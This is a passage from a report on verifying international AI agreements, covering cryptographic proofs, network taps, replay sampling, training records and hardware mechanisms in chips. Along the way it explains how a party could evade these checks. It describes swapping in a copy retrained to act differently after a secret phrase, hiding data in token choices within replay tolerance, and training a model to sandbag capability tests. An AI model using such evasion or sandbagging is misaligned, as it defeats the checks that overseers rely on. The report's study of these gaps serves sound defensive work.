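With *a* = 10 and *b* = 20, the differences are −3 and −15, and the formula gives 200 − 60 − 150 + 45 = 35, which is 7 × 5. The differences reveal nothing about 7 or 5 if *a* and *b* are random and the computers never reuse them for other secrets. In the real calculation, even *a*, *b* and the result stay split into shares. At the end, the two sides combine only their shares of the score.

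All this communication makes the method very slow. In *PUMA*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2023) needed about five minutes to produce one token from a Llama model with 7 billion weights. At that speed, the 100,000 tokens in B's test would take 347 days, or about 17 hours if A and B ran all 500 questions in parallel on separate sets of servers. If the time grew in proportion to size, a model with 744 billion weights would take about 74 days even in parallel. It may take longer, because *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* warns that the communication scales poorly.

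*PUMA* also uses three servers and assumes that all of them follow the procedure and that no two pool their data. Rivals could not make these assumptions, so they would have to find a neutral operator for the third server and add protection against cheating, which takes more time. They would also need a proof that A's shares came from the committed weights, since A could otherwise substitute a harmless model undetected.

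A compromise that takes less computation is to run the model in an enclave and use multi-party computation only for a small, sensitive step, such as adding up the scores. In B's test, this could keep the answer key secret, but the questions would still be in the enclave.

### Errors in the proof software

A valid proof shows only that some numbers satisfy the equations. If the programmers leave out an equation, a false claim can still have a valid proof. Without *m*(*m* − 1) = 0, for example, A could give M a mark of −60 on one question and turn a true score of 150 into 90 or less.

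Google found a better way for a future quantum computer to break elliptic-curve cryptography, a family of methods that protects much of the internet and many cryptocurrencies. Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* explains that the company published a zero-knowledge proof so that others could verify the result without learning how to carry out the attack. Bischoff's *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results* reports that a team led by the computer scientist Keegan Ryan quickly found that the proof could also certify false claims, including the impossible claim that the attack needed none of a basic type of logical operation. Google corrected the flaw in April 2026.

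Bischoff adds that the algorithm stayed secret for only a few days. A zero-knowledge proof hides how somebody achieved a result but confirms that the result is possible, and that alone can encourage others to look for the method. In AI, a proof that a small, cheap model had passed a hard test would have the same effect.

Better auditing can reduce the risk of such errors. The security firm Trail of Bits spent six months building tools to examine Miden, a system that can generate proofs about many programs. Dahlgren (2026) reports in *Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI* that the team found an unchecked input that would have let a dishonest Prover forge signatures and steal users' money. The team also produced 95 computer-checked proofs that parts of Miden's core library work correctly. A and B could each commission such a review, because the equations and the checking software contain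 no secrets. Each side could also write its own checker and compare results.

### The weaknesses found in December 2026

The mathematical assumptions behind these proofs could also be wrong. Many of the shortest proofs rely on elliptic curves. A computer can easily multiply a point on such a curve by a secret number, but recovering that number from the result is supposed to be infeasible. Some systems also use pairings, an operation on special curves that lets the Verifier check a multiplication between hidden numbers. Anyone who could recover the secret numbers could forge a convincing proof of a false score.

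On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) told the operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics that quantum computers should not be able to break. Anthropic (2026) explained part of the reason three days later in a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at each company, working independently, had discovered during tests of unreleased models that certain cryptographic methods used to secure the internet are weaker than people believed. The flaws come from the mathematics itself, so they are as old as the methods. They do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the American standards agency, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public.

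The statement names no algorithm, and the companies are not publishing their methods. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the chief technical officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre as calling the discovery new and valid. The chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed, advised people to assume that the discovery concerns anything using elliptic curves or RSA, an older method based on factoring large numbers (Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

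Specialists disagree about how much the NSA's wording reveals. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that the common 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the agency's earlier guidance preferred larger curves.

Of the algorithms that the NSA told operators to look for, pairing-based cryptography is the most relevant to proofs about AI models. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, points out that it is on the NSA's list, but that the agency usually recommends only one algorithm per family, so being listed does not mean that an algorithm is insecure. int08h (2026), in *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked*, notes that no public paper describes the weakness and leaves open whether it extends to pairings.

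A more direct warning came on 6 December, when Abrams (2026) reported in *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* that the foundation considers a cryptographic system used by privacy apps such as Tornado Cash vulnerable to today's computers. Tornado Cash uses zero-knowledge proofs to let users withdraw money without revealing which deposit was theirs. If the weak part is the curve behind those proofs, AI proofs built on the same curve could be forged too. Both *zkLLM* and the software that Uddin and colleagues used rely on elliptic curves.

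In many of these systems, the random masks hide the weights completely, however much computing power the Verifier has. B could therefore store A's proof for decades without learning anything about M, even if someone broke the curve. But the same weakness could let A forge a proof, so B can trust the proof only if A didn't know about the weakness when making it.

Two American companies and the American government know about a weakness that they have not described publicly, so China would have good reason to reject any American proof that might depend on it. American officials could have the same worry about a Chinese proof because, as Anthropic and OpenAI point out, American laboratories are not the only ones doing this research.

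The most promising replacement is a proof system that uses only hash functions. These proofs are larger, often hundreds of kilobytes, but a state could easily send and store them. No public evidence from December points to a weakness in the main hash functions. One of NIST's post-quantum signature standards is built from hash functions, so the companies' assurance about those standards is mildly encouraging. New designs can still fail. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how an AI model helped researchers significantly weaken HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers.

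Using enclaves would not avoid the problem, because their attestations depend on digital signatures, which often use elliptic curves too. A and B could hedge by requiring two proofs of the same score from systems with different mathematical foundations. A would then have to break both systems to lie about M. The second proof would perhaps double the bill, but a state can afford that.

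## Showing that the tested model is the one in use

Suppose B accepts that the weight file behind A's commitment scored 90 out of 500. A could leave that file unused and run its public services, ministries and research on a different model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives a commercial example of such a swap, in which a routing service secretly switches to another model to cut costs, and warns that users cannot reliably detect this from the answers. B is in a worse position because it may never see what A's internal systems produce.

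Attestations from the chips that produce the answers would show B that A is using the tested model, but only if B trusted A's chips. The main alternative is to record what enters and leaves A's data centres in a form that A cannot change later, then rerun a random sample with the tested weights to see whether it gives the reported results. This check is called replay.

### From a cable to a verdict

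Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, sets out a full system of this kind. It is a working draft from MIRI that invites specialists to find its mistakes, and it assumes that both sides are hostile states with the best hackers in the world. In the invented example it would work like this:

1. A request reaches a group of A's AI chips through a cable fitted with a network tap, a device that copies or fingerprints the data passing along it. The model's answer leaves the same way.
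2. The tap hashes the data in groups of packets, the small units in which networks carry data. It does not interpret the content.
3. The hashes go to B. A gets an identical copy and checks that B is receiving nothing else.
4. A keeps the original data and a list of which hashes belong to which requests and answers.
5. Later, perhaps months later, B picks some of the hashes at random.
6. A feeds the matching data, the weights and the technical details of the original run into a small, jointly guarded data centre.
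7. Computers there check that the data match B's hashes and that the weights match the commitment from the test. They replay the request and compare the result with the record.
8. If everything matches, the site releases a minimal message, such as the list of hashes that passed.

The hashes commit A to its answers, so A cannot rewrite one after learning that B has picked it. If A cannot produce data that match a chosen hash, it fails the check outright. A replay that gives a different result leads to an investigation, because A may have lied or the equipment may have malfunctioned.

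The cable also carries login sessions, file transfers and software updates. A could disguise another model's answer as a downloaded document, which nobody can replay. To rule this out, A would have to show that nearly everything leaving the chips was produced from what went in. Cankaya does not settle how far a working data centre could do this.

### How the tap works

B will not believe hashes from a device that A controls, and A will not let B's device read A's customers' data and send out messages unchecked. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that aims to satisfy both without any processor that both have to trust. Hardware that B trusts computes the hashes, and a passive splitter gives A an exact copy of everything this hardware sends. The splitter can be as simple as glass fibres fused together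 so that the light divides between them. A computes the same hashes from its own records, so A would notice any extra message.

B's hardware could still hide a signal in the timing of the light pulses or in their physical properties. A's equipment therefore receives the hashes and resends them on its own schedule. Another splitter lets B's hardware confirm that A passed them on unaltered.

The device also has to stop A from smuggling out the results of hidden work. Each packet has a header with addresses and other technical fields, some of which the sender can fill freely. For example, a server that opens an outside connection picks a port number from a range of about 28,000, enough to hide almost 15 bits. The device overwrites such fields with random numbers that neither side controls. A and B each commit to a random string, then both reveal their strings, and the device combines them. If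 A's string is 1011 and B's is 0110, the device writes a 1 wherever they differ and gets 1101. The result is unpredictable as long as either side chose at random. The device also releases packets on a fixed schedule, since the gaps between them could carry a message.

B might try to recover A's data by hashing guesses and looking for a match. A chatbot often sends its answer one token at a time, and a typical model has about 200,000 possible tokens, so B could hash them all. A specialised chip that computes 200 trillion hashes a second could try every sequence of three tokens within a month. If only about 1,000 tokens are plausible at each point, it could search sequences of nearly seven tokens in the same time. Cankaya and colleagues therefore recommend sending at least ten tokens at a time, or hashing about 100 packets together.

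A's storage costs would be modest. For a site with 100,000 AI chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a year of outgoing data would fill at most 1,260 petabytes. Ordinary hard disks of that capacity would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. The taps would cost even less if they were placed only at the edge of the site. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates their upfront cost at under 0.01% of the data centre's.

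These are estimates for a device that exists only as a design. The only measurement comes from a simulation in the programming language Python, which handled about 39 megabits per second. The imagined site would send out roughly 8,000 times as much. But most of the parts are already in use elsewhere. Stock exchanges use similar taps to timestamp trades, and other researchers have built equipment that cleans packet headers at 100 gigabits per second. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

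A more serious limit is that a tap at the edge of the building can only record what leaves it. A could use an undeclared model inside to help design its next one, and none of that model's answers would cross the tap. Smaller boundaries would help. Cankaya suggests monitoring groups of a few hundred chips each, so that work passing between groups is also recorded. B can also compare the declared work with the chips' capacity, since chips that are busy producing M's answers have little time for anything else.

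Even then, all outgoing data has to pass through the tap. Radio signals and power lines can carry data past it, and Cankaya considers it much more realistic to keep such leaks below a kilobit per second than to eliminate them. At one kilobit per second, a one-terabyte weight file would take about 250 years to leak, but a 200-token answer would take only a few seconds.

### Why an honest replay can give a different answer

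Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition affects the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, then loses the other 4 in the same way. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then rounds 1,008 up to 1,010. AI chips divide up their sums differently depending on the type of chip, the software and the number of requests they process together.

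These differences are usually tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, they can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then be different too. A replay can avoid this by running the recorded answer through M in a single pass, as a zero-knowledge proof would, and checking whether M would plausibly have chosen each token. Models also pick partly at random among the likely tokens, so A has to record the seed, the number from which its software generates those random choices.

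DiFR, a method that Karvonen and colleagues published in 2025, measures how far the recorded tokens depart from those a trusted copy of the model selects with the same random seed. Honest runs provide a baseline for how much departure to expect. In the researchers' tests, 300 tokens were enough to distinguish a model compressed to 4 bits per weight from the original with an AUC above 0.999. AUC is the chance that a random dishonest record looks more suspicious than a random honest one.

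Any tolerance also lets A hide messages in its choice of tokens. Rinberg and colleagues measured this hidden capacity in 2025 on a Qwen model with 30 billion weights. With a false-positive rate of 0.01%, their check left A less than 0.5% of the capacity it would have without any check. Cankaya and colleagues convert this to about 0.1 bits per token. At that rate, a site with 200,000 busy chips could leak 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This worst case assumes that A controls every answer, but it exceeds all the other leaks through the tap by orders of magnitude.

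A tolerance can also hide a carefully made substitute. Compression to 4 bits disturbs calculations throughout a model, so it is fairly easy to detect. But if A retrained a copy of M to behave differently only after a secret phrase, the copy might give nearly the same answers as M to everyday requests, and replaying those requests would probably not reveal the substitution.

Cankaya would prefer to reproduce the original arithmetic exactly, so that no tolerance is needed. A would have to log the type of chip, the exact weights, the way it divided the model among chips, the software versions and the number of requests processed together. Only the last of these changes from moment to moment. Software can use this log to imitate the order of operations, even on different hardware. Cankaya has demonstrated this on a Qwen model with 4 billion weights, using a program not yet optimised for speed.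 DeepSeek has published software that gives identical results however it groups the requests. According to Cankaya and colleagues, it supposedly slows a frontier model only minimally. If the arithmetic can be reproduced exactly, B can also ask for hashes of M's intermediate calculations, which would reveal a substitute model even if it happened to produce the same words.

### How many answers to replay

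If a fraction *f* of A's answers came from another model and B replays *n* answers chosen at random, the chance that B catches at least one false answer is

$$P = 1-(1-f)^n$$

With *f* = 1% and *n* = 300, this gives 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The result does not depend on the total number of answers, so 300 replays work as well for a billion answers as for a million.

| Answers replayed | Chance of catching 1% substitution | Chance of catching 0.1% substitution |
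|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | more than 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | nearly 100% | 95% |

Repeated checks also make detection more likely. If A uses another model for 0.1% of its answers all year and B replays 300 answers each month, B's chance of catching at least one substituted answer rises from 26% after one month to 97% after twelve.

The formula assumes that B chooses at random from a complete record, and that A committed to the record before it knew what B would choose. It also assumes that every false answer fails its replay. If the tolerance lets half of the false answers through, the 95% falls to 78%. Sampling cannot find answers that A serves from an undeclared data centre, because they are not in the record.

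Sampling works badly when a single answer matters. Suppose A uses a forbidden model for one answer in a million, to plan a cyberattack. B would need to replay about three million answers for a 95% chance of finding one from the forbidden model. Sampling can therefore deter A from running a public service or a large research programme on an untested model, but not from consulting one occasionally.

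False alarms limit how strongly B can react. If equipment faults spoil one record in 1,000, 300 replays have a 26% chance of producing at least one mismatch even when A is innocent. Cankaya points out that a mismatch alone doesn't show whether a lie, a software bug or a cosmic ray caused it. The agreement will soon collapse if B treats every mismatch as a violation, but if B accepts every excuse, A can cheat and blame the hardware. The two sides would need to test the system together to learn how often mismatches occur without cheating, and agree in advance on what A must disclose after one.

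Cankaya still thinks the odds favour B, because a state that wants to stay in the agreement has to hide every instance of cheating. A state that plans to leave soon, or expects no real punishment, has much less reason to avoid cheating.

### Records of how the model was trained

A will soon update M, and B cannot tell from a new hash what changed. B could demand a new test after each update, or check how A produced the new weights from the old ones. Training is also a computation, so A can record it and B can have parts of it replayed.

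Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning in 2021, mainly so that developers could show that they had trained a model they claimed to own. The developer saves the weights at intervals, along with the order of the training data, and a checker reruns some of the training between saves. Other researchers later found ways to forge these records by exploiting the checker's tolerance for rounding errors.

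*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) applied the idea to arms control. In this scheme, AI chips occasionally store a fingerprint of the weights in their memory, and the developer keeps a record of each training run. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips, and the developer must show which run produced the fingerprints they find. Governments must also track where chips go, because a developer could otherwise train in secret on chips unknown to inspectors.

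*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a working version for fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts an existing model. It is designed for customers who pay a cloud company to fine-tune a model whose weights they may not see. A model processes data through a stack of layers and adjusts its weights in thousands of small steps, so the training run is divided into blocks, such as four layers over eight steps. The company saves and hashes the numbers that enter and leave each block. After training, the customer picks blocks at random, and an enclave recomputes them and reports whether the results match, without ever having to hold the whole model.

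For language models with 8 billion and 14 billion weights, recording slowed training by 11% to 36%, depending on the size of the blocks. For the smaller model, it produced at least 131 gigabytes of records for every 2,048 training examples. If the records grew in proportion, a million examples would need about 64 terabytes.

The chance of detection depends heavily on the type of cheating. These are the results for the 8-billion-weight model, Llama-3.1-8B, in blocks of four layers and eight steps:

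| What the company does | Blocks checked | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Skips half of the training steps | 5%, at random | 99.3% |
| Replaces 10% of the training data | 20%, at random | 35.9% |
| Replaces 10% of the training data | 10% of the blocks where data enter | 97.8% |
| Alters 10% of the weights | 50%, at random | 50.0% |

If B mainly fears that A will slip in forbidden material, it should concentrate its checks on the blocks where data enter. B should also wait to check until A has committed to the whole run, because A could learn from early checks which parts B tends to skip. Altered weights are much harder to catch, since A can make the change at a single step. But B already has the hash of the finished file, and could require A to commit to the weights after every update and use only those weights.

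Jin and colleagues also tested whether tampering could go undetected within the rounding tolerance. For training, successful tampering required changes orders of magnitude larger than ordinary rounding errors. But for answers replayed in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in AI, ordinary rounding errors were sometimes as large as the changes an attacker would need. Jin and colleagues recommend checking answers with at least 32-bit numbers, which would use more memory and chip time. Their method also relies on enclaves, which a state can break if it owns the server. A and B would therefore have to recompute the blocks in the jointly guarded data centre instead.

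A frontier training run is far larger than fine-tuning. It can occupy an entire data centre, and its chips exchange far more data than a model's answers contain. Cankaya thinks B would have to draw the boundary around the whole cluster or tap the fast links inside it, probably recording only random samples. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, describes growing interest in checking only inference, which means running a finished model. Such checks could support an agreement to stop all training. Lui calls checks on training arguably more demanding, but they would allow an agreement under which some training continues, which developers might accept more readily.

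### A small data centre that both sides guard

Replay needs a site where computers can process A's weights and customer data without revealing them to B, and where A cannot fake the result. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack and colleagues propose a small data centre that both rivals inspect and guard. Cankaya's overview describes in detail what such a site could contain.

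Under that plan, the site holds at least three small clusters, one that A trusts, one that B trusts and one from a third party, so A and B do not have to agree on a single trustworthy computer. The clusters have different suppliers, hardware and software. All three receive the same data and carry out the replay separately. If their verdicts differ, only the fact that they disagree leaves the site. To fake a pass, A would have to corrupt the other two clusters as well as its own so that all three gave the same false result. The whole installation might fit in three server racks.

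Each side vets the parts that contain no chips, such as the fibre splitters, the one-way optical links and the enclosure. Inspectors can examine a splitter under a microscope or take randomly chosen parts to a laboratory. Cankaya considers vetting chips this way close to hopeless. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by altering the chemical treatment of its silicon, without changing its visible layout. Three decades of work on warhead inspection have produced no jointly trusted electronics beyond extremely simple chips.

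B cannot fully trust even the fast AI chips in its own cluster, because they are too complex to check. It would therefore control them with a very simple computer that gives them the inputs but not the result A recorded, such as a set of intermediate numbers. Without access to that result, a sabotaged chip cannot just copy it.

The plan is demanding for A, because B's cluster has to read M's weights to replay anything. Cankaya would put the site inside A's data centre, so that no secret data leave the premises, even encrypted. A single site shared by many data centres would be easier to guard, but A would then have to send its weights there.

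If the seal fails, B could obtain the weights, customers' conversations and training data, and a single storage drive can hold a terabyte of this material. Cankaya warns that even a leak of a few bits could be consequential. For example, B could program its cluster to report a false mismatch whenever M has some secret property, such as more than 100 layers. Each false alarm would give B one bit, so the two sides need to agree on how many mismatches they will tolerate before they investigate.

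Someone must also erase the machines before they leave the site or start another job. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* tests a method that does not require trusting the machine. The checker sends a short random number, and the machine expands it into data that fill its entire memory, computing each piece by hashing earlier ones. The checker then requests random pieces and allows about a millisecond for each. In Amodo's tests of ordinary memory, recomputing a missing piece would take at least 65,536 hashes, but the processor could compute only about 40,900 in that time. A correct reply within the limit therefore shows that the piece was stored in memory, and enough such replies show that almost no room was left for anything else.

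Amodo tested the method on servers with Nvidia H200 chips and estimated how long it would take to erase a tray of the newer GB200 system. Erasing the working memory would take about 43 minutes, and erasing the disks as well would take around 24 hours. The test drive had an advertised speed of 4,000 megabytes per second, but averaged about 160 when the researchers filled it completely. Amodo expects to leave less than one gigabyte unerased, because the machine needs some software to run the procedure. One gigabyte is about 0.1% of a one-terabyte weight file, so A's model would be reasonably safe. But B's 500 questions would easily fit in that space, so B should not load them onto a machine that A will later take away. Machines without disks would be quicker to erase, and the two sides could also agree to destroy the equipment on the spot.

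Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually make the site unnecessary. Anthropic's work on provable inference is about this use, in which a developer commits to a model and then proves that it produced a given answer. B would still choose answers at random, and A would need to prove only those. At *zkLLM*'s speed, 300 proofs for a model with 13 billion weights would take about 67 hours on one chip. However, a proof covers a version of M that uses whole numbers, which may not reproduce the recorded answers exactly. Cankaya calls imitating the original rounding inside a proof an open problem.

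### Trials in 2026

Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* reports that on 28 July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the American government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot that combines network taps and DiFR on one rack of H200 chips. It is also studying whether passive splitters work on the much faster links inside a data centre. Whether B can monitor those links soon and at a reasonable price depends largely on the result.

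Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a testbed in which researchers try to defeat such mechanisms. It has fitted measuring equipment to racks of H100 servers in a research cluster. A government-funded red team, whose job is to break the system, has technical authority over the test plan and publishes the results, including the failures. The red team's independence matters because a firm that designs or sells a mechanism has little incentive to disclose the mechanism's weaknesses.

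In the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, judges that the tools are not ready to deploy. If states agreed to pause training today, they would probably have to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let them switch the data centres back on. Cankaya wants a system that states could install in weeks or months with parts they can already buy, at less than 10% of the cost of the hardware it monitors.

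A single rack is a fair test of hashing and replay, because a larger site mostly needs more of the same equipment. It provides much less evidence about whether a site with 100,000 chips and thousands of cables can be guarded against the state that owns it. Amodo cites as a model the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which the United States and the Soviet Union measured each other's nuclear tests. The equivalent for AI would be to let Chinese and American specialists attack the same racks, and each other's taps, before either government had to rely on the equipment.

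## AI chips and attached devices that report or limit their own use

A network tap records only what passes along its cable, so A could still use an undeclared model inside the building. The chips, or devices sealed in with them, could report such use. This kind of function, which researchers call a hardware-enabled mechanism, can report a chip's location, record its computations, or block work that breaks a rule. A government might accept location reports but reject any chip that can block work, because whoever controls the rules could use them to switch the chip off.

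### Where a chip is

Location checks rely on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. The Verifier sets up a landmark, a server that it controls in a known place. The check then has three steps:

1. The landmark sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a private key stored inside it and sends the signature back.
3. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature against the maker's certificate.

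Light travels through glass fibre at about 200,000 km per second. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be no farther away than

$$d_{\max} = \frac{200{,}000\ \text{km/s} \times 0.010\ \text{s}}{2} = 1{,}000\ \text{km}$$

The chip's owner can delay the reply but cannot make it arrive early. The true distance is usually well below the limit, because cables rarely run straight and the chip needs time to sign the reply. A radio link can be faster than fibre, so a cautious Verifier would use the speed of light in air, about 300,000 km per second, which would make the limit 1,500 km.

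Whether that is good enough depends on the distances involved. Suppose the United States wants to know that chips sold to Singapore have not gone to China. Hainan island is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so a reply to a landmark in Singapore within 10 milliseconds rules it out. But Beijing is only about 950 km from Seoul, so the same reply to a landmark in Seoul would not rule out Beijing. The Verifier would need a reply within about 3 milliseconds to rule out the nearest stretch of China's coast. To tell one data centre from another, it would need landmarks very close by, and each tenth of a millisecond that the chip spends signing would add 10 km to the chip's maximum possible distance from the landmark.

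A timely reply does not show what the chip is computing or for whom. Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, notes American lawmakers' concern that Chinese companies can use restricted chips remotely, without importing them. The reply also shows only where the private key is, so an owner who extracted the key from the chip could answer from a cheap computer beside the landmark. The attacks on enclaves suggest that a state could do this. A missing reply does not prove smuggling, because chips also break. If 3% of the chips at a site with 100,000 broke down each year (an invented rate), 3,000 would stop replying, and the owner could claim that smuggled chips were among them unless it had to hand over the broken ones.

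Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, already offers optional software that uses the chips' confidential-computing functions and can indicate which country they are in (The Decoder, *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*). On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require the software, called Fleet Intelligence, for cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips. It covers more than 100,000 chips, about as many as one very large data centre holds. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the US Commerce Department's audits use the software's records.

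Three days later Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. Huang also explained why Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, in June 2025. According to Mollman, Nvidia's inspectors had the impression that Megaspeed did not want them to look at some of the boxes in its data centres. Huang said he believed Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. Software could perhaps have confirmed this sooner, but only if Megaspeed had installed it on every machine.

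### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require some check of this kind on exported American chips. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. According to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, senators planned in July to add it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports China's reaction to that plan.

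*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by 4 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed had agreed to attach three export-control bills. These are presumably the same three, but the text was not yet available. The act was therefore close to passage but not yet law.

The Chip Security Act may not require location signals. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists three alternatives: periodic audits at the customer's site, certification by an American company that keeps control of the chips, and signals to a trusted landmark server. It also lets the government approve others. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) notes that the March version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose a requirement. Rehman, who has no legal background, also objects that "periodic" audits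 need not be random, so a smuggler might have time to move chips back before the auditors arrive.

The March text applies only to chips that leave the United States or change hands abroad. It would help the United States track American chips in other countries, but would give China no information about the much larger number in American data centres. A mutual agreement would need the same function in both countries' chips, with landmarks that the other side trusted.

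### A second processor beside the chip

To record or refuse work, a device has to monitor what the AI chip is doing. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), commissioned by the British government research funder ARIA, proposes adding a small guarantee processor between the chip and everything it connects to. This processor would read all data and instructions entering or leaving the chip, and could also read part of the chip's internal state. It would encrypt outgoing data and sign statements about the chip's work.

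Both processors sit with their memory inside an enclosure that detects tampering. If someone tries to open it, a separate circuit erases the processors' secrets, including the key that signs the statements. The designers could also have this circuit permanently disable the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses. Recent attacks on enclaves placed a cheap device between a processor and its memory. To do that here, an attacker would first have to get through the enclosure.

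In the invented example, A could use these processors to prove that it trained M with fewer than 10²⁶ operations:

1. Each guarantee processor counts the operations that its chip performs during training.
2. The processors exchange signed counts over encrypted links and add them up.
3. They sign a statement that the total is below 10²⁶, and attach the hash of M's weights.

B would not learn the exact total or the number of chips. Suppose A uses 10,000 chips for 30 days, and each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and is busy half the time. The total is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, well within the limit. But if A resumed training M in seven more runs of the same size, the total would reach 1.04 × 10²⁶, which is over the limit. The count therefore has to stay with the weights, so that each run starts from the previous run's total.

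Petrie and colleagues suggest that the guarantee processor could also enforce the limit by testing a model regularly during training and blocking further training if the score rose too high. They think automatic blocking would help against terrorists who do not fear punishment and states powerful enough to resist it. They concede that nobody knows how to make such tests reliable if the developer trains the model to do badly on them.

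Both sides might prefer to use these devices to share a model. A could encrypt M so that it ran only on approved devices in B's territory, with its safeguards in place. B could then use M privately but could not copy or alter it, and A could not withdraw it.

All this requires an enclosure that a state cannot defeat even with years to try. A fault in the guarantee processor would also be serious, because the processor has access to the weights and everything else the owner wants to protect. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider physical protection less established than cryptography and harder to verify formally. They therefore expect that states may need to design the enclosure together from scratch, but could probably base much of the guarantee processor on existing designs.

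### Slow links between groups of chips

An agreement could also make large training runs impractical by limiting the traffic between groups of chips. Training divides the work among thousands of chips, which must keep combining their results. In the simplest method, each group sends a correction for every weight in the model after every step. Running a finished model needs far less traffic, because only prompts and answers have to enter and leave the group.

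Suppose A may connect chips at full speed in groups of 256, but each group may send out only 100 megabytes per second. If every chip produces 2,000 tokens a second, at four bytes each, a group's answers take up about 2 megabytes per second, well under the limit. Training a model across several groups requires them to exchange corrections to its weights at each step. For a model with 744 billion weights, at two bytes per weight, the corrections come to about 1.5 terabytes, which a group would need just over four hours to send. Over 100,000 steps, these exchanges alone would take about 47 years.

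Developers can train over slower links, though, by having each group take several hundred steps before combining its results with the others and by compressing what it sends. If A's groups exchanged corrections once every 500 steps and used half a byte per weight, the same run would need 200 exchanges of about an hour each, less than nine days in total. Lowering the limit to 10 megabytes per second would raise that to 86 days and still leave five times the capacity that the answers need. The two sides would have to set the limit close to everyday needs and revise it as training methods improved.

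A limit on links does not stop a group from training a small model or adapting an existing one. Petrie and colleagues list a maximum cluster size as a minimal rule for small-scale uses, where more detailed checks would be excessive. The guarantee processor could enforce the rule by accepting fast connections only from listed neighbours. Network equipment outside the chips, including the taps used for replay, could also enforce it, but A could bypass that equipment with an extra cable unless someone guarded the site.

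### Who made the chip

None of these mechanisms reassures a state that suspects the chip itself. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export limits. A backdoor is a hidden way to control a chip or reach its data. According to The Decoder, the regulator asked whether Nvidia's products could give the United States access. Nvidia emphatically denied this and argued that hidden controls would create weaknesses for hackers to exploit.

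The accusation had some political basis. Reuters had reported that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former particle physicist, planned a bill to track chips after sale and prevent those without a valid export licence from starting up. Foster thought much of the tracking technology was already in Nvidia's chips. His proposal was for future chips, so it is not evidence of a secret function in the H20, and no public evidence has shown one. But Nvidia could not easily prove that the H20 had no such function, because its designs are proprietary and customers cannot see inside the finished product. The United States has raised similar suspicions about telecoms equipment from the Chinese company Huawei.

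Publishing the design would help, and Aarne and Petrie point to open projects such as OpenTitan, which develops a security chip that anyone can study. Yet even a public design can contain a subtle weakness. People have long speculated that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American cryptographic standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. Aarne and Petrie propose that an international team ask for a detailed justification of every design choice, which would make a deliberate flaw harder to explain away.

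Inspectors would then need to check that the factory had built the published design. They could pick finished chips at random, remove one layer at a time, photograph each layer and compare the pictures with the design files. As with replayed answers, if the maker had altered 1% of the chips, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one altered chip. But the inspectors might not recognise it, because sabotage can leave a chip's visible layout unchanged. The inspection also destroys the chips, so no chip that has been fully checked this way can be used afterwards.

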